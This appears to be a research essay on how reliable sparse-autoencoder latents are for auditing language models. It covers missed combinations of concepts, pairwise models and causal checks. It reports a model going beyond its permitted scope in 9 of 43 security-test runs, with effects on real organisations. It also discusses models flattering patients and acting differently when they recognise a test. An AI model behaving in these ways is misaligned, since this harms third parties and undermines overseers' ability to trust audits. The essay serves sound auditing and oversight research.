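Suppose an auditor has one latent for medical advice and another for flattery, and wants to find conversations that contain both. Each latent detects 95% of cases when its concept occurs alone. If the presence of one concept doesn't affect the other latent, and their errors are independent, both will be active in 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, of the conversations the auditor is looking for. But if each latent detects only 60% of cases when the other concept is present, both will be active in 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%.

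The figure of 36% still assumes independent errors. If the two latents miss the same conversations, they could jointly detect up to 60%, and if they miss different ones, as few as 20%. With the original 95%, the possible range is only 90% to 95%, so assuming independence is much riskier when the detectors are weak.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 conversations, of which 1,000 contain only medical advice, 200 contain only flattery, and 20 contain both. Each latent is also wrongly active in 1% of the conversations that lack its concept.

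| Rule for flagging a conversation | Rate for each latent when both concepts are present | Real cases flagged, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both latents active | 95% | 18 | 12 |
| Both latents active | 60% | 7 | 12 |
| Either latent active | 60% | 17 | 1,315 |

Testing the latents separately would hardly reveal the problem. Over all 10,000 conversations, one would still detect about 94% of the medical advice and the other about 92% of the flattery, because the combination is too rare to lower either rate much. The auditor would read the flagged conversations, confirm seven real cases and, assuming a detection rate of 90%, estimate a total of about eight, when the true number is 20.

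Latents could lose accuracy in this way if they switch off, as some latents for "shovel" did in "yellow shovel", or if absorption causes a more specific latent, such as one for reassuring patients, to fire instead of the general one for flattery. With absorption, the auditor could recover many of the missed cases by adding the specific latent to the search, but only after noticing that it exists.

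An inactive latent is thus weaker evidence that a concept is absent than its ordinary test results suggest. Suppose that before looking inside the model, the auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a piece of medical advice is flattering. If the flattery latent detects 95% of cases, finding it inactive lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it detects only 60% of flattery in medical advice, the chance falls only to about 4%.

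The auditor might instead add the two activations and flag any conversation with a high total. This avoids some misses, but a latent's activation has no fixed upper limit, unlike the scores of the neuron for red squares. If the cut-off is 1.5, a flattery activation of 2 is enough by itself to flag a conversation about cooking. Capping each activation at 1 would prevent this, though a borderline conversation could still be flagged if a high activation on one latent made up for a lower one on the other.

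A judge who gives one overall score could make the same error. In the Mythos 5.2 audit, for instance, very clear signs that the model recognised a test might lead a judge to accept a doubtful link between that awareness and the model's actions. There is no evidence that this happened, but scoring the awareness and its influence separately would make it possible to check.

### Is a good hypothesis enough?

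Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that researchers didn't know to look for. In one of their examples, researchers used an SAE to find latents that predicted clicks on news headlines, then turned the latents' labels into hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. Anyone can test such a hypothesis by marking which headlines fit the description and counting the clicks. This test doesn't use the latent, so it doesn't matter whether the latent missed half of those headlines.

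Treating labels as hypotheses to test is a good reply to the objection that they are incomplete, and it works for combinations of labels too. If the labels on two latents lead an auditor to suspect that a model flatters patients, the auditor can ask the model medical questions and read the answers. A wrong hypothesis takes some time to test but doesn't end up in the audit's conclusions. Peng and colleagues accept that unreliable latents directly harm tasks such as detection and steering, where the concept is fixed in advance. Audits involve both forming hypotheses and working with fixed concepts, so how much the reply helps depends on the claim the auditor is making.

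| Claim | Is a hypothesis from latents enough to start from? | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model sometimes flatters patients | Yes | One clear example in its outputs |
| It flatters 2% of patients | Only for deciding what to count | A random sample, or the latents' error rates on this combination |
| It never flatters patients | No | A search with a known and low rate of misses |
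| It flattered this patient because it recognised a test | Yes | An experiment that changes whether it recognises a test |

The third kind of claim, which includes Anthropic's claim about unnoticed misalignment, is the hardest to support. Discovery can only produce hypotheses about concepts that some latent responds to. If the SAE has no latent for a combination of concepts, and the latents for its parts don't activate when the parts occur together, the auditor may never think to test for the combination.

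The auditor can't check the last claim by marking which texts fit, as with headlines, because an unspoken belief doesn't appear in the text. Checking it with the same latent would be circular. Peng and colleagues give an example of a better check. A language model wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. The researchers confirmed this by changing the model's internal activity.

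### What better checks would cost

The most direct remedy is to test labels on new examples of the combinations that matter. Testing one pair takes little work. If the latents worked independently, an auditor would expect them to detect about 18 of 20 conversations that contain both medical advice and flattery, compared with about seven in the bad case. Huang and colleagues had a language model write most of their test sentences for labelled concepts, and over 95% of the sentences they checked were valid. A test of combinations would also need borderline examples, and controls in which an irrelevant topic replaces one of the concepts.

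Auditors would have too many combinations of labels to test them all. Fifty labels form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so testing 100 examples of each pair alone would require 122,500 texts. Auditors would have to test only the pairs on which their conclusions depend, which is reasonable for a known risk but would miss problems in combinations they did not expect.

Graded scores would preserve information that a yes-or-no label discards. An auditor could score a conversation for flattery, for medical advice and for the combination, rather than reporting only that it counted as "flattery AND medical advice". Readers could then see whether borderline cases had passed because of one strong part. Graded scoring takes annotators more work, and the results are harder to summarise in one percentage. The scores would also need a clear definition, because a middling score could reflect either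 mild flattery or uncertainty about whether there was any.

A pairwise term lets a detector learn that two latents behave differently together than they do separately. An auditor building a detector would fit the term to labelled examples of the pair. To predict a model's behaviour, Ma and colleagues fitted such terms to the effects of removing latents. Their model for 16 latents estimates 137 numbers (a constant, 16 single effects and 120 pair effects), and they used 256 altered runs for every prompt. A model for 100 latents would have 4,950 pair effects, and fitting them separately would take thousands of runs per prompt.

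On five difficult benchmarks, combinations of latents chosen with pairwise models made the correct answer more likely than those chosen by sums. Ma and colleagues also found that the loss from choosing by sums was larger where the additivity residual was high. From the tenth of prompts with the lowest residuals to the tenth with the highest, it roughly doubled in Gemma and Llama and grew about fivefold in Mistral. An auditor could therefore estimate the residual first, which needs fewer runs, and add pairs only where it is high.

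Causal checks test whether the model uses what the label describes. To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, an auditor could weaken the relevant direction in its activations, or rewrite the prompt to look less like a test, and compare the results. This would supply the estimate that cheema finds missing from the Mythos 5.2 system card. Each comparison needs many runs because a model's responses can vary. Weakening a direction can also disturb other features that overlap with it, so the auditor would have to repeat the experiment with unrelated directions of the same size.

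Finally, auditors can look for evidence that doesn't depend on labels. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) starts from Claude Mythos 5's behaviour. In nine of 43 runs of a security test by the UK AI Security Institute, the model went beyond the permitted scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. Establishing this didn't require a theory of how the model's features combine.

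Searches for such behaviour can be expensive, and they miss things. When Anthropic looked for unauthorised access in its own security tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts with internet access that this search had left out. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found all four incidents again and no others as serious. The result is reassuring, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four.

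An auditor also can't tell from the transcripts whether Claude recognised that the systems were real. The auditor could investigate this without labels by repeating the tests in a sealed copy of the environment and varying how obvious it is that a system belongs to a real organisation. If Claude stopped when the signs were clear, that would suggest it had misread the original situation. If it continued, the auditor would still have to consider whether it had recognised the new environment as a test.
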